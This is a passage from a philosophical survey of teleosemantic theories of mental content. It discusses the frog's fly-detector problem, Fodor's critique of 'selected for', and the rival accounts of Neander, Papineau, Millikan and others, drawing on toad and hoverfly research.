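In a thought experiment, the frogs at two lakes have exactly the same history of strikes at flies and effects on survival. A slow, harmless slug that contains proteins X lives near one lake, though no frog has ever met one. Near the other lake, the only alternative source of those proteins is a poisonous beetle. According to the test, the frogs near the slugs have a detector for proteins X, and the frogs near the beetles have a detector for flies, even though neither slugs nor beetles have ever made any difference to a frog. This counterintuitive result also contradicts the selected-effects theory that the test was supposed to help. That theory defines a trait's function by what past traits of its type did, and the detectors did the same things at both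 lakes.

Artiga objects that knowing what frogs would have done would teach us about slugs, beetles and the disadvantages of evolving a new detector. He stresses that his objection is not that this knowledge would be hard to get. He also doesn't distrust counterfactuals in general, since he accepts Sober's use of them.

The objection may also apply to Fodor's own theory of content, which makes a similar comparison even though Fodor denied that selection could distinguish between the candidates. On his theory, the frog's signal is about flies because the connection between black specks and the signal depends on the connection between flies and it, and not the other way round. Fodor does not derive this dependence from natural selection. Artiga suggests that Fodor's theory fails for the same reasons as the test, but does not work out the argument.

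Ignoring the difficulty of evolving new detectors would not repair the test. If frogs could easily have evolved any detector for any prey, the slugs and beetles would no longer matter, but frogs would always have tracked whatever did them the most good. The test would then again favor "fitness-enhancing thing" over every other candidate.

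## Does the ambiguity show that natural selection has no definite targets?

Jerry Fodor thought the problem extended well beyond the frog. He argued that if nothing in the history of selection decides between flies and small dark moving things, then nothing decides between any two properties that always occur together, and biologists cannot say what any trait was selected for. Fodor made this argument in *Against Darwinism* (2008) and expanded it with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They accepted that species evolve and share ancestors, but doubted that natural selection explains how. If they are right, the selected-effects theory fails even for the heart.

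### Fodor's argument

The argument starts from a logical difference between "selected" and "selected for". If elephants live in Africa, anyone who selects elephants also selects things that live in Africa. But elephants may have been selected for their big ears and not for living in Africa, even if exactly the same animals have both properties. Philosophers call expressions like "selected for" intensional, which means that replacing a description with another of the same things can turn a true statement into a false one. "Believes that" is also intensional, but "selected" is not.

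The rest of the argument can be put as five premises.

1. The theory of natural selection explains traits by what they were selected for, so it has to distinguish between properties that always occur together.
2. That distinction depends on what would have been selected if the properties had come apart.
3. Only two things could settle what would have been selected: the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
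4. Natural selection is not an agent and has no intentions.
5. There are no laws about which traits win.

It follows that the theory cannot say which of two such properties was selected for.

Fodor illustrates the third premise with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots. Unlike natural selection, she has a goal in mind, which is to get the best price, so she is still selecting for price. If short-rooted zinnias sold better, she would choose those.

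Fodor supports the fifth premise by arguing that the value of a trait depends heavily on circumstances. Being green hides an animal only if its surroundings are green, and an animal that is hard for predators to find may also be hard for mates to find. He compares selection with getting rich. We can explain how Genghis Khan and Andrew Carnegie each got rich, but it doesn't follow that there is a theory of getting rich. He thinks biologists' explanations are historical narratives, like the explanation that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge. That explanation may be true even if there is no law about mud and battles.

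Fodor concluded in the earlier paper that there is very likely no such thing as selection for. But in a later reply to critics, written for the paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call it "preposterous" to deny that one of two linked traits may cause fitness while the other does not, or that scientists can find out which. They object instead that natural selection, as Darwin's theory describes it, responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and linked traits have the same correlation.

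Given this concession, a selected-effects theorist could accept the later position and still say that hearts are for pumping. Neander's definition of function requires an effect that caused selection, but it doesn't require selection to detect that cause.

### Causes without minds or laws of selection

The third premise looks weakest. In *It Got Eaten* (2010), a review of the book, Godfrey-Smith describes animals whose outer colour always goes with the colour of some internal part. A predator spots one of these animals because it is poorly camouflaged, and eats it. The outer colour helped cause this death and the inner colour did not. If we can say this about one animal, we can say it about a thousand, and about the better camouflaged animals that survive and spread. This is selection for an outer colour, described without reference to an agent or a law of selection.

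It is also true that the survivors would have done as well with a different inner colour. But Godfrey-Smith thinks this statement only summarises what we learned by looking at how the animals lived and died. Under Fodor's second premise, we must establish such statements first.

Fodor came close to conceding the point. He wrote that the structure of Sober's sorting toy determines which property it sorts by. As Sober replied in 2008, this is a third option besides minds and laws, and there seems to be no reason why mechanisms in nature could not do the same.

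Fodor could answer that every cause must fall under some law. Philosophers disagree about that, and Sober takes no side. Even if Fodor is right, the law need not be about selection. Rosenberg (2013) agrees with Fodor that there are no laws of selection, but thinks evolutionary biology can still distinguish linked properties. His example is haemoglobin, which binds oxygen and also reflects red light. Animals would have done worse if it had bound oxygen badly, but not if it had reflected red light badly. Rosenberg says the laws of physics and chemistry, applied to conditions on Earth, are enough to make this true.

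Nobody in the dispute rejects the fourth premise, but it may be less important than Fodor supposed. Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, argues that breeding is a special case of natural selection, in which human tastes determine which dogs reproduce, as predators' tastes might elsewhere. The grandmother's intentions can also differ from the causes of her plants' success. If she picks red zinnias because she wrongly believes that red ones sell best, she is selecting for price in Fodor's sense, but the plants reproduce because they are red. Biologists who say there was selection for a trait are making a claim about what caused the organisms to reproduce, not about anyone's intentions.

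### Whether there are laws of selection

Sober also rejects the fifth premise. He points out in his 2010 paper that the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet physicists do not conclude that gravity is lawless. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity includes only masses and distances, whereas a law of selection would need a separate entry for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. They say they have been told that Central Park alone has more than ten thousand species.

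Sober's counterexample is the geneticist R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population of 60 males and 40 females mates at random and produces 120 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring and the females three. If sons and daughters require the same resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will have more grandchildren than parents who produce sons, and there will be selection for producing daughters. The model contains no reference to a particular species, and it applies to populations that have never existed.

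Sober thinks the model, stated carefully, is a mathematical truth, but Rosenberg denies that mathematical truths can support claims about what would have caused what. Sober thinks it matters little whether we call the model a law, because Fodor's argument requires only generalisations that cover merely possible cases. He also sees no need for a single law covering all selection. Physicists have separate laws for gravity and electricity, and biologists can have separate models of when selection favours an even sex ratio and when it favours altruism.

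This seems a good answer to the claim that biology contains only narratives. It is less helpful with the case of the heart, since we can't use a model of the sex ratio to determine whether hearts were selected for pumping or thumping. The stronger reply to Fodor is that we don't need a law of selection to answer that question.

### The demand for a mechanism

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think these replies miss their point. Scientists can run experiments to separate two linked traits, but natural selection can't, so they ask how it could distinguish them. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher responded in the *Boston Review* in 2010 that the traits are distinguished by what they cause. If dark moths survive better because they are dark, no further mechanism has to pick out their colour. Fodor compared this with saying that a telephone's ringer needs no mechanism because a ringer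 is, by definition, something that incoming calls cause to ring.

The comparison is unfair because biologists can investigate how dark colouring helps a moth. They can study how birds find moths, just as an engineer can study how a telephone rings. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also want a general mechanism that comes between a trait's causing success and selection for that trait. Sober replies that these are the same fact, so nothing could come between them.

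The paperback reply objects that this makes the theory empty. If "selected for" means "caused reproductive success", then it explains nothing to say that a trait was selected for because it caused reproductive success. Yet in a letter to the *Times Literary Supplement*, excerpted by the blog Why Evolution Is True in *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an "egregious misreading"* (2010), the same two authors were content to let the connection be true by definition. They were right not to worry about it, because biologists want to explain why polar bears are white now, and the fact that whiteness helped earlier bears survive is a substantive answer, whatever "selected for" means.

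### Properties that cannot be separated

The replies work well for linked properties that could occur separately, even if they never have. Their implications are less clear when the properties cannot occur separately, or when both contributed to success.

Fodor's 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, discusses the spandrels of San Marco in Venice, an example the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made famous in 1979. Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces between arches that hold up a dome, and geometry guarantees that any such dome will have them. Fodor says the arches were selected for and the spandrels were not, but only because an architect decided it. He asks which of the two would have been selected for if cathedrals grew in the wild.

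No experiment could remove the spandrels and leave the arches. But an engineer could find out what each part contributes, whether or not there was an architect, by tracing how the dome's weight reaches the ground. Godfrey-Smith's method of looking at what a trait does therefore covers cases that Sober's experiments cannot. In a letter about the essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the related objection that the concept of a spandrel depends on there being adaptations, since a by-product has to be a by-product of something.

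The same essay asks whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their environment. The causal replies do not settle which description is correct here. A bear in the snow goes unnoticed because both it and the snow are white, so its whiteness helps by making it match. Both whiteness and matching contributed to success, whereas the heart's thumping did not.

The frog is like the bear in this respect. In his critical review, *What Darwin Got Wrong by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini*, Pigliucci (2010) says that there was selection *for* capturing flies, but only selection *of* the tendency to catch small dark objects. That treats the prey's appearance as merely accompanying success, but Artiga showed, in criticizing the counterfactual test, that it was a cause of success. Fodor was right that selection is compatible with more than one description in such cases,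 but he was wrong to infer that the frog's strike wasn't selected for anything. The history supports saying that it was selected for several things.

### Rosenberg's response

Rosenberg accepts that selection cannot give a brain state one definite content, and concludes that brain states have no such content. He made a similar argument in 1986, long before Fodor's attack on Darwin.

He first tries to free biology from the problem by saying that traits are only ever selected against, never selected for. On this view, the environment filters out traits that fall below some local threshold, and the rest persist. Suppose a harmful gene sits next to a beneficial one on a chromosome. The two spread together until the chromosome happens to break between them, and only then can selection remove the harmful gene on its own.

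This describes linked genes well, but we still have to distinguish causes. When Godfrey-Smith describes camouflage in terms of selection against, we need to say whether the animals died because of their outer colour or their inner colour. Rosenberg makes the same point when he distinguishes the effects of haemoglobin's two properties. Fodor's argument doesn't undermine biology because such causal facts exist, and changing "for" to "against" adds little.

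Rosenberg's argument about the mind starts from the claim that natural selection is the only process physics allows that can build things that appear to have purposes. He counts learning by reward as a similar process within a single life. If brain states have content, he argues, it must therefore come from selection. But selection cannot determine whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "fly or pellet" if no frog ever met a pellet. He concludes that the signal has neither as its definite content, and that human thoughts have no definite content either.

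Fodor and Rosenberg agree that if Darwin's theory explains minds, then thoughts have no definite content. Fodor takes it for granted that thoughts do have definite content, so he concludes that the theory does not explain minds. He then extends his argument against the theory to natural selection in general. Rosenberg is more confident in Darwin's theory than in definite content, so he rejects definite content. He still accepts that brain states track things in the environment and guide behaviour, but he denies that any of them has the content of one particular statement.

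Rosenberg has better examples than the pellet, because catching pellets never helped a frog. "Fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" would make the same point, and they all describe things that did help. But the survival of several candidates doesn't show that a signal has no content. It might show only that the content is imprecise, which is a milder conclusion than the one Fodor feared. Rosenberg's argument also depends on there being no other source of content. He points out that decades of work on rival theories, including Fodor's own, have produced no agreed success, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that none will succeed.

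### Functions and contents

Fodor distinguished two worries that his critics often treated as one. One is about "selected for" in general, and he thought it the more serious. The other is about mental states, which can differ in what they are about even when their effects are the same. Parents might protect their children because they care about them, or because they care about spreading their own genes. If both motives produced the same behaviour, parents with either motive would have the same number of surviving children.

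The critics have a good answer to the first worry but a weak one to the second. We can describe a heart's pumping and its thumping first, and then investigate which of them helped the animal. A teleosemanticist cannot take this approach to the content of a thought, because selection is supposed to give the thought its content.

A trait's function can also have more than one correct description. A biologist who says that the frog's strike was selected for catching small dark moving things, and also for feeding the frog, has reported two facts about the same history. Giving the frog's signal two contents is more of a problem, because a signal that meant both "small dark moving thing" and "food" would be correct and mistaken about the same inedible pellet.

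## Is the function the effect closest to the part itself?

A trait usually helps an animal through a chain of effects, and one way to identify its function is to choose the effect it produces most directly. The heart pumps, which circulates the blood, which carries oxygen to the tissues, which keeps the animal alive. Selection favoured hearts because of the whole chain, but the later effects also depend on blood vessels, lungs and other parts. In 1995, Neander proposed that a part's specific function is the first effect in its chain, and she concluded that the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving. In 2013 and 2017, she defended much the same conclusion with a theory about what sensory systems can respond to.

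### The specific function

Neander's rule uses Cummins's method of explaining a complex system by dividing it into parts and describing what each part contributes. We can divide an animal into a circulatory system, a digestive system and so on, then divide the circulatory system into the heart, the vessels and the blood. To find a part's specific function, we keep dividing until that part appears as an undivided component. Its specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at that level.

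The reason for choosing the most immediate effect is that its absence shows that the part itself has malfunctioned. Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, explains this with Neander's mountain antelopes. Suppose an antelope has a trait T that normally alters its haemoglobin, but its oxygen uptake does not rise. T may have failed, or the antelope may have bad lungs. We can be sure that T is at fault only if the haemoglobin is unaltered. Altering the haemoglobin is therefore T's specific function.

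We can't apply this rule until we have decided what the part is. If the trait is the altered haemoglobin, and not whatever alters it, its first effect can't be altering haemoglobin. Its first effect must be something narrower than oxygen uptake, such as binding oxygen, because uptake also needs working lungs. This isn't a defect in the rule, since different parts should have different functions.

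Neander did not deny that the later effects are functions too. She used the rule to decide when a part is malfunctioning. If blocked Fallopian tubes prevent a female mammal from conceiving, her ovaries are not helping her to conceive, but no biologist would say the ovaries are malfunctioning.

### Whether remote effects are functions at all

Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, go further than Neander and argue that a trait's nearest effect is its only function, and that later effects are just benefits that normally follow. Their main argument is that different parts of an organism have different functions. If keeping the animal alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and the lungs, and all organs would have the same function.

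They support this with Buller's argument from repair. When a car's engine stops, every part of the engine is failing to make the car go. A mechanic who replaced the crankshaft for that reason, when the fault was elsewhere, would be wasting time. They make a similar argument from medicine. An animal that can't find a mate doesn't reproduce, but that doesn't mean its heart is diseased.

These arguments show that each part needs a function of its own, but not that it has no others. The heart and the lungs could share the function of keeping the animal alive while only the heart had the function of pumping. Neander's version allows for this, and the mechanic can still use it to find the right part. Fagerberg and Garson think her version is needlessly complicated, because it lets a trait perform one of its functions while failing at another. But they have to reinterpret a good deal of ordinary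 biology. Physiologists say that a motor neuron has the function of contracting a muscle. On Fagerberg and Garson's view, that is shorthand, and the neuron's function is to release acetylcholine, the chemical that makes the muscle contract.

It can also be hard to say which effect is nearest. Fagerberg and Garson define the nearest effect as something the part does, but not by doing something else. Their example is the heart's pumping, though elsewhere they say that the heart's function is to beat. But a heart pumps *by* beating, and in an animal that has lost most of its blood, it may beat while moving very little blood. If only nearness matters, beating is the better answer, though it seems odd to say that a heart that beats without pumping anything has done its whole job.

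### Dividing up the frog

In 1995, Neander applied the rule to the frog's detector and took the detector's most immediate effect to be detecting small dark things. Papineau objects that detecting something is not an effect. The detector's effects are that the tongue shoots out, catches a small dark thing, catches a fly and gets the frog food. The nearest of these is the tongue's movement. "Detecting" is too close in meaning to "representing", which is what a teleosemantic theory is supposed to explain.

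Neander suggested to Papineau in correspondence that the nearest effect might be shooting out the tongue in response to small black things. Papineau replied that "shooting out the tongue in response to flies" and "shooting out the tongue in response to food" also describe that movement.

The rule gives other answers for other parts of the frog.

| Part of the frog | Nearest effect | What the next effect also needs |
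|---|---|---|
| Visual detector | produces a signal | a working tongue |
| Tongue and its muscles | shoots out when the signal arrives | a signal that gives the right direction |
| Prey-catching system, from eye to tongue | catches prey | a working swallowing mechanism |
| Feeding system, including the gut | gets nutrients into the blood | the rest of a healthy body |

The rows concern different things, so they do not conflict. But it is hard to say what the signal represents, because it contributes to the success of the detector, the prey-catching system and the feeding system.

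Papineau argued in 2016 that the signal belongs to the prey-catching system. If we divide the feeding system into a part that catches prey and a part that swallows it, we can describe how the two work together without mentioning the signal. The signal appears only when we divide the prey-catching part further. That part has the specific function of catching flying insects, and it has not malfunctioned if the frog then fails to swallow or digest them. Papineau concluded that the signal represents that there is a flying insect in a certain direction. He had previously thought that the signal belonged equally to all the nested systems and had no definite content. He says he changed his mind when he saw what Neander's rule could do.

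This is a reasonable way to exclude "stomach filler" and "source of nutrients", because the frog fills its stomach and gets nutrients only after catching the prey. But it does not help us choose between "flying insect" and "small dark moving thing". If the small dark thing is an insect, the frog catches both at once, so these are two descriptions of the same event, and we can't choose between them by looking for the earliest event in the chain.

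Papineau rejects "small dark thing" because a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt. This reason appeals to benefit rather than to the specific function, and it could be used to justify adding further conditions. Bergman asks why the function isn't to catch flying insects that are not poisonous. When a frog catches an insect but fails to swallow it, we can blame the swallowing mechanism. But when the insect is poisonous, we can't blame another mechanism, because no other part of the frog has the job of making sure its prey is safe.

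### What desires are for

Papineau had first used the rule for animals that have beliefs and desires. On his account, the content of a desire is the result it has the function of bringing about. The content of a belief is then the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. An animal might want to eat a fly rather than just any food, as a person might want chocolate. If this desire and some belief together make the animal shoot out its tongue, the belief is that a fly is within reach, since nothing else would satisfy the desire.

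But a desire also has a chain of effects. A hungry person's arm moves, a spoon enters their mouth, food reaches their stomach, and they digest it, stay healthy, survive and reproduce. Papineau shortens this chain by removing effects from both ends.

- The early effects depend on what the person believes. Someone who thought that the food was in a cupboard across the room would walk there instead of lifting a spoon. So lifting the spoon is not something that the desire for food is always supposed to produce.
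- The late effects depend on other organs. If the person's stomach does not digest the food, the fault is in the stomach, and the desire has still done its job.

What remains is getting food into the stomach, which Papineau takes to be the desire's specific function.

Papineau compares people with two imaginary kinds of creature. "Simpletons" have no separate beliefs and desires, and each of their internal states always triggers the same behaviour. "Super-brains" do whatever they believe will maximise their reproductive success. If a super-brain chooses badly and has fewer offspring than it could have had, its psychology has failed. People differ from both because they change their behaviour when their beliefs change, and they want things like food and shelter for their own sake. Papineau would go on drinking beer even if he found out that it reduced his reproductive success. He suggests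 that our ancestors could not have worked out quickly and reliably which actions would maximise reproduction, so selection gave them desires for results that tended to accompany reproductive success.

The frog in the philosophical literature has a simple mind, and Papineau doubts that real frogs are much different. Separate channels of visual information guide a frog in catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping looming threats. Damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact. A frog seems to have no central system in which its desire for food could combine with its beliefs.

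The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several desires that do not fit Papineau's account. Someone might want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, which nobody's ancestors did. Others want the weather to be sunny, but their desire cannot make it sunny. Papineau could reply that selection gives content to some basic desires, and that people form new desires by recombining the concepts in the basic ones, but he would need to explain how this works.

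The content of basic desires is also disputed. The standard approach identifies a desire's content with an effect that the desire has the function of producing. Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, calls this approach "deeply problematic" and objects that most naturalistic philosophers have simply assumed that some version of it will work. He proposes a different account of basic desires that is meant to give them determinate contents.

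Papineau's own examples suggest that the rule may not give a definite answer. In 1998 he held that the desire for food is for food in the stomach. In 2016 he held that getting food into the stomach is not part of the function of the frog's prey-catching system, because the frog's swallowing mechanism might fail. By the same reasoning, the human desire would be for food in the mouth, since a person's swallowing can also fail through no fault of the desire. He could answer that people swallow because they want to eat, whereas frogs have a separate mechanism for swallowing. But then the content of a desire depends on where the system it controls ends, and anatomy may not settle that.

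### What a sensory system can respond to

Neander's later theory starts with what causes an internal state. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called it by far the most developed of the theories that give priority to the producer of a signal over its consumer. For Neander, a system responds to something if that thing causes the system to do something. A sensory system has a response function if selection favoured it for responding to a certain kind of thing by going into a certain state. The state then represents that kind of thing. For example, red things cause a particular change in the human visual system. If selection favoured the system partly for responding to red things in this way, the resulting state represents that something red is there.

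This partly answers Papineau's complaint that detecting is not an effect, because changing into a new state is something a visual system does. It also gives Neander a reason to say that the frog responds to small dark moving things and not to food.

1. Selection can favour a system for being sensitive to something only if past systems of that type were sensitive to it.
2. No frog's eye was ever sensitive to nutrients. If two objects looked the same and moved in the same way, the eye responded to them in the same way, whether or not they were edible.
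3. So selection did not favour the frog's visual system for responding to nutrients. It did not favour the system for responding to flies as such either, since the eye is no more sensitive to an insect's place in biological classification than to its food value.
4. The eye was sensitive to size, darkness and movement. Selection favoured this sensitivity because things with that appearance were often nutritious.

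The argument holds even if every small dark moving thing in the frog's surroundings is a fly, as Fodor supposed. It also avoids the main fault of the counterfactual test, because it concerns what the actual detector was sensitive to rather than which detector might have evolved in its place.

Neander's opponents can accept the history in step 4. They disagree with her about whether the nutrients belong in the content of the signal or only in the explanation of why frogs have it. Her argument seems strong on what the eye has the function of responding to, but it is less helpful with the function of the strike. A trait can have the function of producing an effect it cannot detect, as feathers keep a bird warm without being sensitive to its temperature. So even if the frog's eye has never responded to food as such, the strike may still have the function of getting food.

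Some critics doubt that perception always depends on causes in the way the theory requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Todd Ganson's objection that the visual system estimates distance partly from cues that are statistically related to distance but not caused by it. If a state can represent a property only if the property helps cause that state, these estimates may not count as representing distance.

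### Mistakes without malfunction

Neander also published an argument from error in 1995. If the frog's signal represents food, a healthy frog that strikes at a pellet has misperceived it, even though its eye, nerves and tongue have all worked normally. Neander found it strange to attribute a mistake to an animal in which nothing has gone wrong.

Healthy people often make mistakes. Bergman reports that Neander attributed these to learning and inference, since a person can reason well and still reach a false conclusion. A frog's response to small dark moving things is presumably built in, so learning and inference could not explain its mistakes.

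Papineau rejects the assumption behind the argument. He thinks a trait in a healthy animal can go wrong just because its surroundings are unhelpful. Millikan similarly distinguishes failing to perform a function from malfunctioning, since even a healthy trait may depend on outside conditions or other organs to succeed. A signal set off by a pellet might fail without being defective, as most sperm do.

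Fagerberg and Garson deny that there are failures of this kind. They think many supposed cases come from describing a response function too simply. An unplugged toaster doesn't heat up, but it hasn't failed, because its function is to heat up when it has power and someone presses the lever. A response function fails only if the response doesn't occur under the right conditions, or if it occurs without them. A toaster that heated up while unplugged would be failing in the second way.

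This does not decide the frog's case, because both sides can describe the pellet in these terms. If the detector is supposed to respond to small dark moving things, it did its job. If it is supposed to respond to food, it responded when it should not have, like the toaster in the attic. To exclude the second description, we need Neander's premise that selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog had. Her argument from error therefore seems to add little to the argument from sensitivity.

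Her theory gives the signal a low content but still allows some misrepresentation. If something large and looming produced the signal, the signal would be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. But the theory also implies that a healthy frog is right about the pellet, which some philosophers will find as strange as Neander found the alternative.

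### Worms, bars and toads

Neander supported her account with research into how toads recognise prey, much of it by the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert. A toad that notices prey turns to face it before snapping. Starting in the 1960s, Ewert placed common toads in a glass container, moved small pieces of black cardboard around them, and counted how often the toads turned to follow. He varied the shape of the cardboard to measure how strongly each shape resembled prey to the toads.

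The effect of lengthening a bar depended on how it moved. When the bar moved along its long axis, as a worm does, longer bars made the toads turn more often, up to a limit. When the bar stood on end and moved sideways, longer bars made them turn less often, and they soon ignored it. The toads' interest in squares rose with size and then fell, and very large squares made them try to get away.

Ewert and his colleagues also recorded from cells in the optic tectum, the main visual area of a toad's midbrain. One class of these cells responded more to bars moving lengthwise than to the same bars moving sideways, and their activity roughly matched the toads' behaviour. Electrically stimulating the tectum made toads turn as if they had seen prey. When the researchers damaged a region next to the tectum, in and around the thalamus, toads stopped discriminating and snapped at bars they would previously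 have ignored and large objects they would have avoided. The cells in the tectum also became less selective. The researchers inferred that this region normally inhibits the tectum when an object does not move like prey.

These experiments connect the cells to prey-catching much more closely than recordings from motionless frogs could. They also show that "small, dark and moving" is a crude description of the trigger, since the same bar may attract a toad in one orientation but not in another. And they support Neander's claim that these animals are not visually sensitive to nutrition, because the toads turned eagerly towards cardboard.

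It is less clear that Ewert's experiments show what the signal has the function of representing. Varying the shape of a bar shows what toads respond to. But a biologist would explain their preference for bars that move lengthwise by pointing out that worms move that way and that toads eat worms. A philosopher who thinks the signal represents food can accept all of Ewert's results. On this view, toads recognise food by its bar-like shape and lengthwise movement, and the brain damage made them worse at recognising it.

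Neander's other reason for preferring visible features comes from the science of vision. According to mainstream theories, visual systems represent the surface features of objects first, and only then the deeper properties that matter for survival. This is a good reason to think that early stages of a toad's visual system represent edges and movement, but a weaker one for cells close to the decision to snap, where a deeper property might first be represented.

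### The slide towards light and the retina

Neander's appeal to sensitivity brings back the problem of nearer causes, because ancestral frogs were sensitive to reflected light and to activity in the retina. If we assign content according to what the system was sensitive to, the signal might represent either of these, and Bergman regards both contents as implausible.

Neander added a condition to prevent this. In her 2013 and 2017 versions, a sensory state R represents a thing C, rather than a nearer cause P, if two conditions hold.

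1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to P, it did so because responding to P was a means to responding to C, and not the other way round.

Frogs responded to patterns of light as a means of responding to small dark moving things, not the reverse. The condition therefore excludes the light, and it excludes retinal activity for the same reason.

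The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Price and Artiga both question whether this condition is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory. The two are at least in tension. Frogs responded to small dark moving things to get food, so if ends take priority over means, the signal ought to represent food. Neander can exclude food because no frog's eye responded to it as food. But then she relies on the frog's ends to explain why the signal represents the prey rather than something at the retina, and on the frog's sensitivity to explain why it doesn't represent food. Her earlier rule also favours the nearest effect of a part, whereas the new condition favours a more distant cause. The heart pumps to circulate the blood, yet Neander did not conclude that circulation is its specific function.

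Schulte defends the consistency of Neander's theory but argues that it gives some states the wrong content, certainly in imaginary cases and arguably in real ones such as smell. Smell might cause trouble because a nose responds to a distant object by responding to molecules in the air. The condition therefore seems to favour the object over the odour, even if the animal could not tell one source of that odour from another.

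Schulte's alternative requires, among other things, that the state come from a constancy mechanism, which keeps a perceptual response steady while sensory stimulation changes. For example, people see a departing car as staying the same size although its image on the retina shrinks. Ewert found that toads, within a certain range, likewise choose prey by its actual size and not just by the size of its image. A toad's response therefore does not correspond to any one pattern on its retina, which is a good reason to deny that it represents one. But we could still list all the patterns that produce the response and claim that it represents that one or another of them is present. This difficulty led Dretske to require learning.

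## Is the function the benefit, or the kind of prey that supplies it?

Neander's theory starts from what a frog's eye can respond to. Ruth Millikan starts instead from what frogs gained by responding, and argues that the frog's signal represents food, because acting on it helped only when there was food to catch. Critics reply that by this reasoning the signal would also have to represent everything else a successful meal required. Some later philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by using both the prey's appearance and its benefit to the frog to determine what the signal represents.

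### What the consumer needs

Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, and holds that selection or learning must have fitted the two to work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one of her standard examples, which is much like the vervets' alarm calls. A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger at that place and time, so a splash means there is danger here now.

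Only successes of the usual kind count. If a beaver dived after a false alarm and happened to find food on the bottom, it would benefit, but not in the way that explains why beavers dive at splashes. Millikan calls the usual way "Normal", with a capital letter, meaning the way consumers succeeded on the occasions, however rare, that kept them in existence.

For the frog, the derivation goes as follows.

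1. The function of the consumer, which shoots out the tongue, is to supply the frog with food, since selection favoured prey-catching mechanisms for doing that.
2. We consider only the past strikes that performed this function, and ignore the ones that hit inedible specks.
3. We explain those successes in as little detail as possible. The tongue went to the place that corresponded to the signal, and there was food at that place.
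4. Signals differed from one another as the time and place of the food differed. A signal that occurs now, and directs the tongue to a certain place, therefore means that there is food at that place now.

Bergman quotes Millikan's remark that the producer "had better pay undivided attention to the language of its consumer". The mechanisms that use the signal gain nothing from an object's being dark or speck-like. They also gain nothing from reflected light or an image on the retina, so the theory excludes the nearer causes that were a problem for Neander. The theory doesn't require that the signal ever guaranteed food. The signal and food only had to occur together often enough for frogs to benefit.

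But the derivation relies heavily on its first step, which describes the consumer's function as getting food. If the function were instead to catch small dark moving things, the same reasoning would give the signal a low content, so we still need a reason to prefer the first description.

### The purposes of a hoverfly

*Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan 1990) examines purposes using the example of male hoverflies, which spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any passing female. The biologists Collett and Land reported that the males chase pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges, and only very occasionally a female.

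A male intercepts a female by making one turn and accelerating in a straight line, rather than by continually turning towards her as she flies. This works because females are about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he first sees them at a distance of about 0.7 metres. The turn he needs then depends only on the image on his retina. It equals the angle of the image from the centre, minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, the sum is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns 130 degrees.

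Millikan compares three rules that we might use to describe his behaviour.

- The proximal rule is the formula for the turn, which mentions only the image on the retina.
- The distal rule is "If you see a female, catch it."
- The "overkill rule" is to chase anything that makes an image of about half a degree on the retina.

Male hoverflies obey the overkill rule very reliably and the distal rule much less reliably. Yet Millikan holds that they have the purpose of following the proximal and distal rules but not the overkill rule. Males became ancestors only by catching females, which they did by making the right turn, and chasing birds contributed nothing to this.

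She adds that an explanation should leave out any detail it doesn't need. Suppose males have a blind spot and never react to images moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in one direction. A rule with an exception for those speeds would describe their behaviour exactly. But the exception never helped a male to breed, so it isn't part of his purpose.

Millikan thus accepts that one mechanism can have two purposes, one of them a means to the other. A male that chases a bird achieves the means but not the end. To get a single answer, she appeals to what she calls the most proximate normal explanation, the least detailed account of how the mechanism usually performed its function. She thinks this account would mention only the distal rule.

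### Fertile mates and uninfected flies

Neander objected in 1995 that catching a female was not enough for a chase to contribute to later generations. The female also had to be fertile and live long enough to lay eggs, and the eggs had to hatch into offspring that could breed. If the signal represents everything that had to be true for this to happen, a male misrepresents the world whenever he chases an infertile female or one that a bat is about to eat.

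The same difficulty arises for the frog's signal. Eating a fly did not benefit a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby. Millikan's derivation therefore seems to give the signal a content like "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

The rule about unnecessary detail does not help here. We can explain a male's success without mentioning the blind spot, but we cannot explain why he had offspring without mentioning the female's fertility. Millikan could say that the consumer's job ends when the male catches a female, and that other systems handle what happens later. But then it is hard to see why the frog's signal should represent food. Nutrients benefit a frog only after it has caught and digested its prey, just as fertility benefits a male hoverfly only after he has caught and mated with a female.

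Another suggestion is that the absence of poison is not a cause of the predator's success, and that poison is just something that could have prevented it. Explanations do not usually list everything that could have gone wrong but didn't. Artiga agrees that this may rule out some candidates, but doubts that it will rule out enough. Biologists can usefully explain a predator's success by citing the prey's nutrients, particular proteins, small size or closeness, and none of these is merely the absence of an obstacle.

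### What the producer can detect

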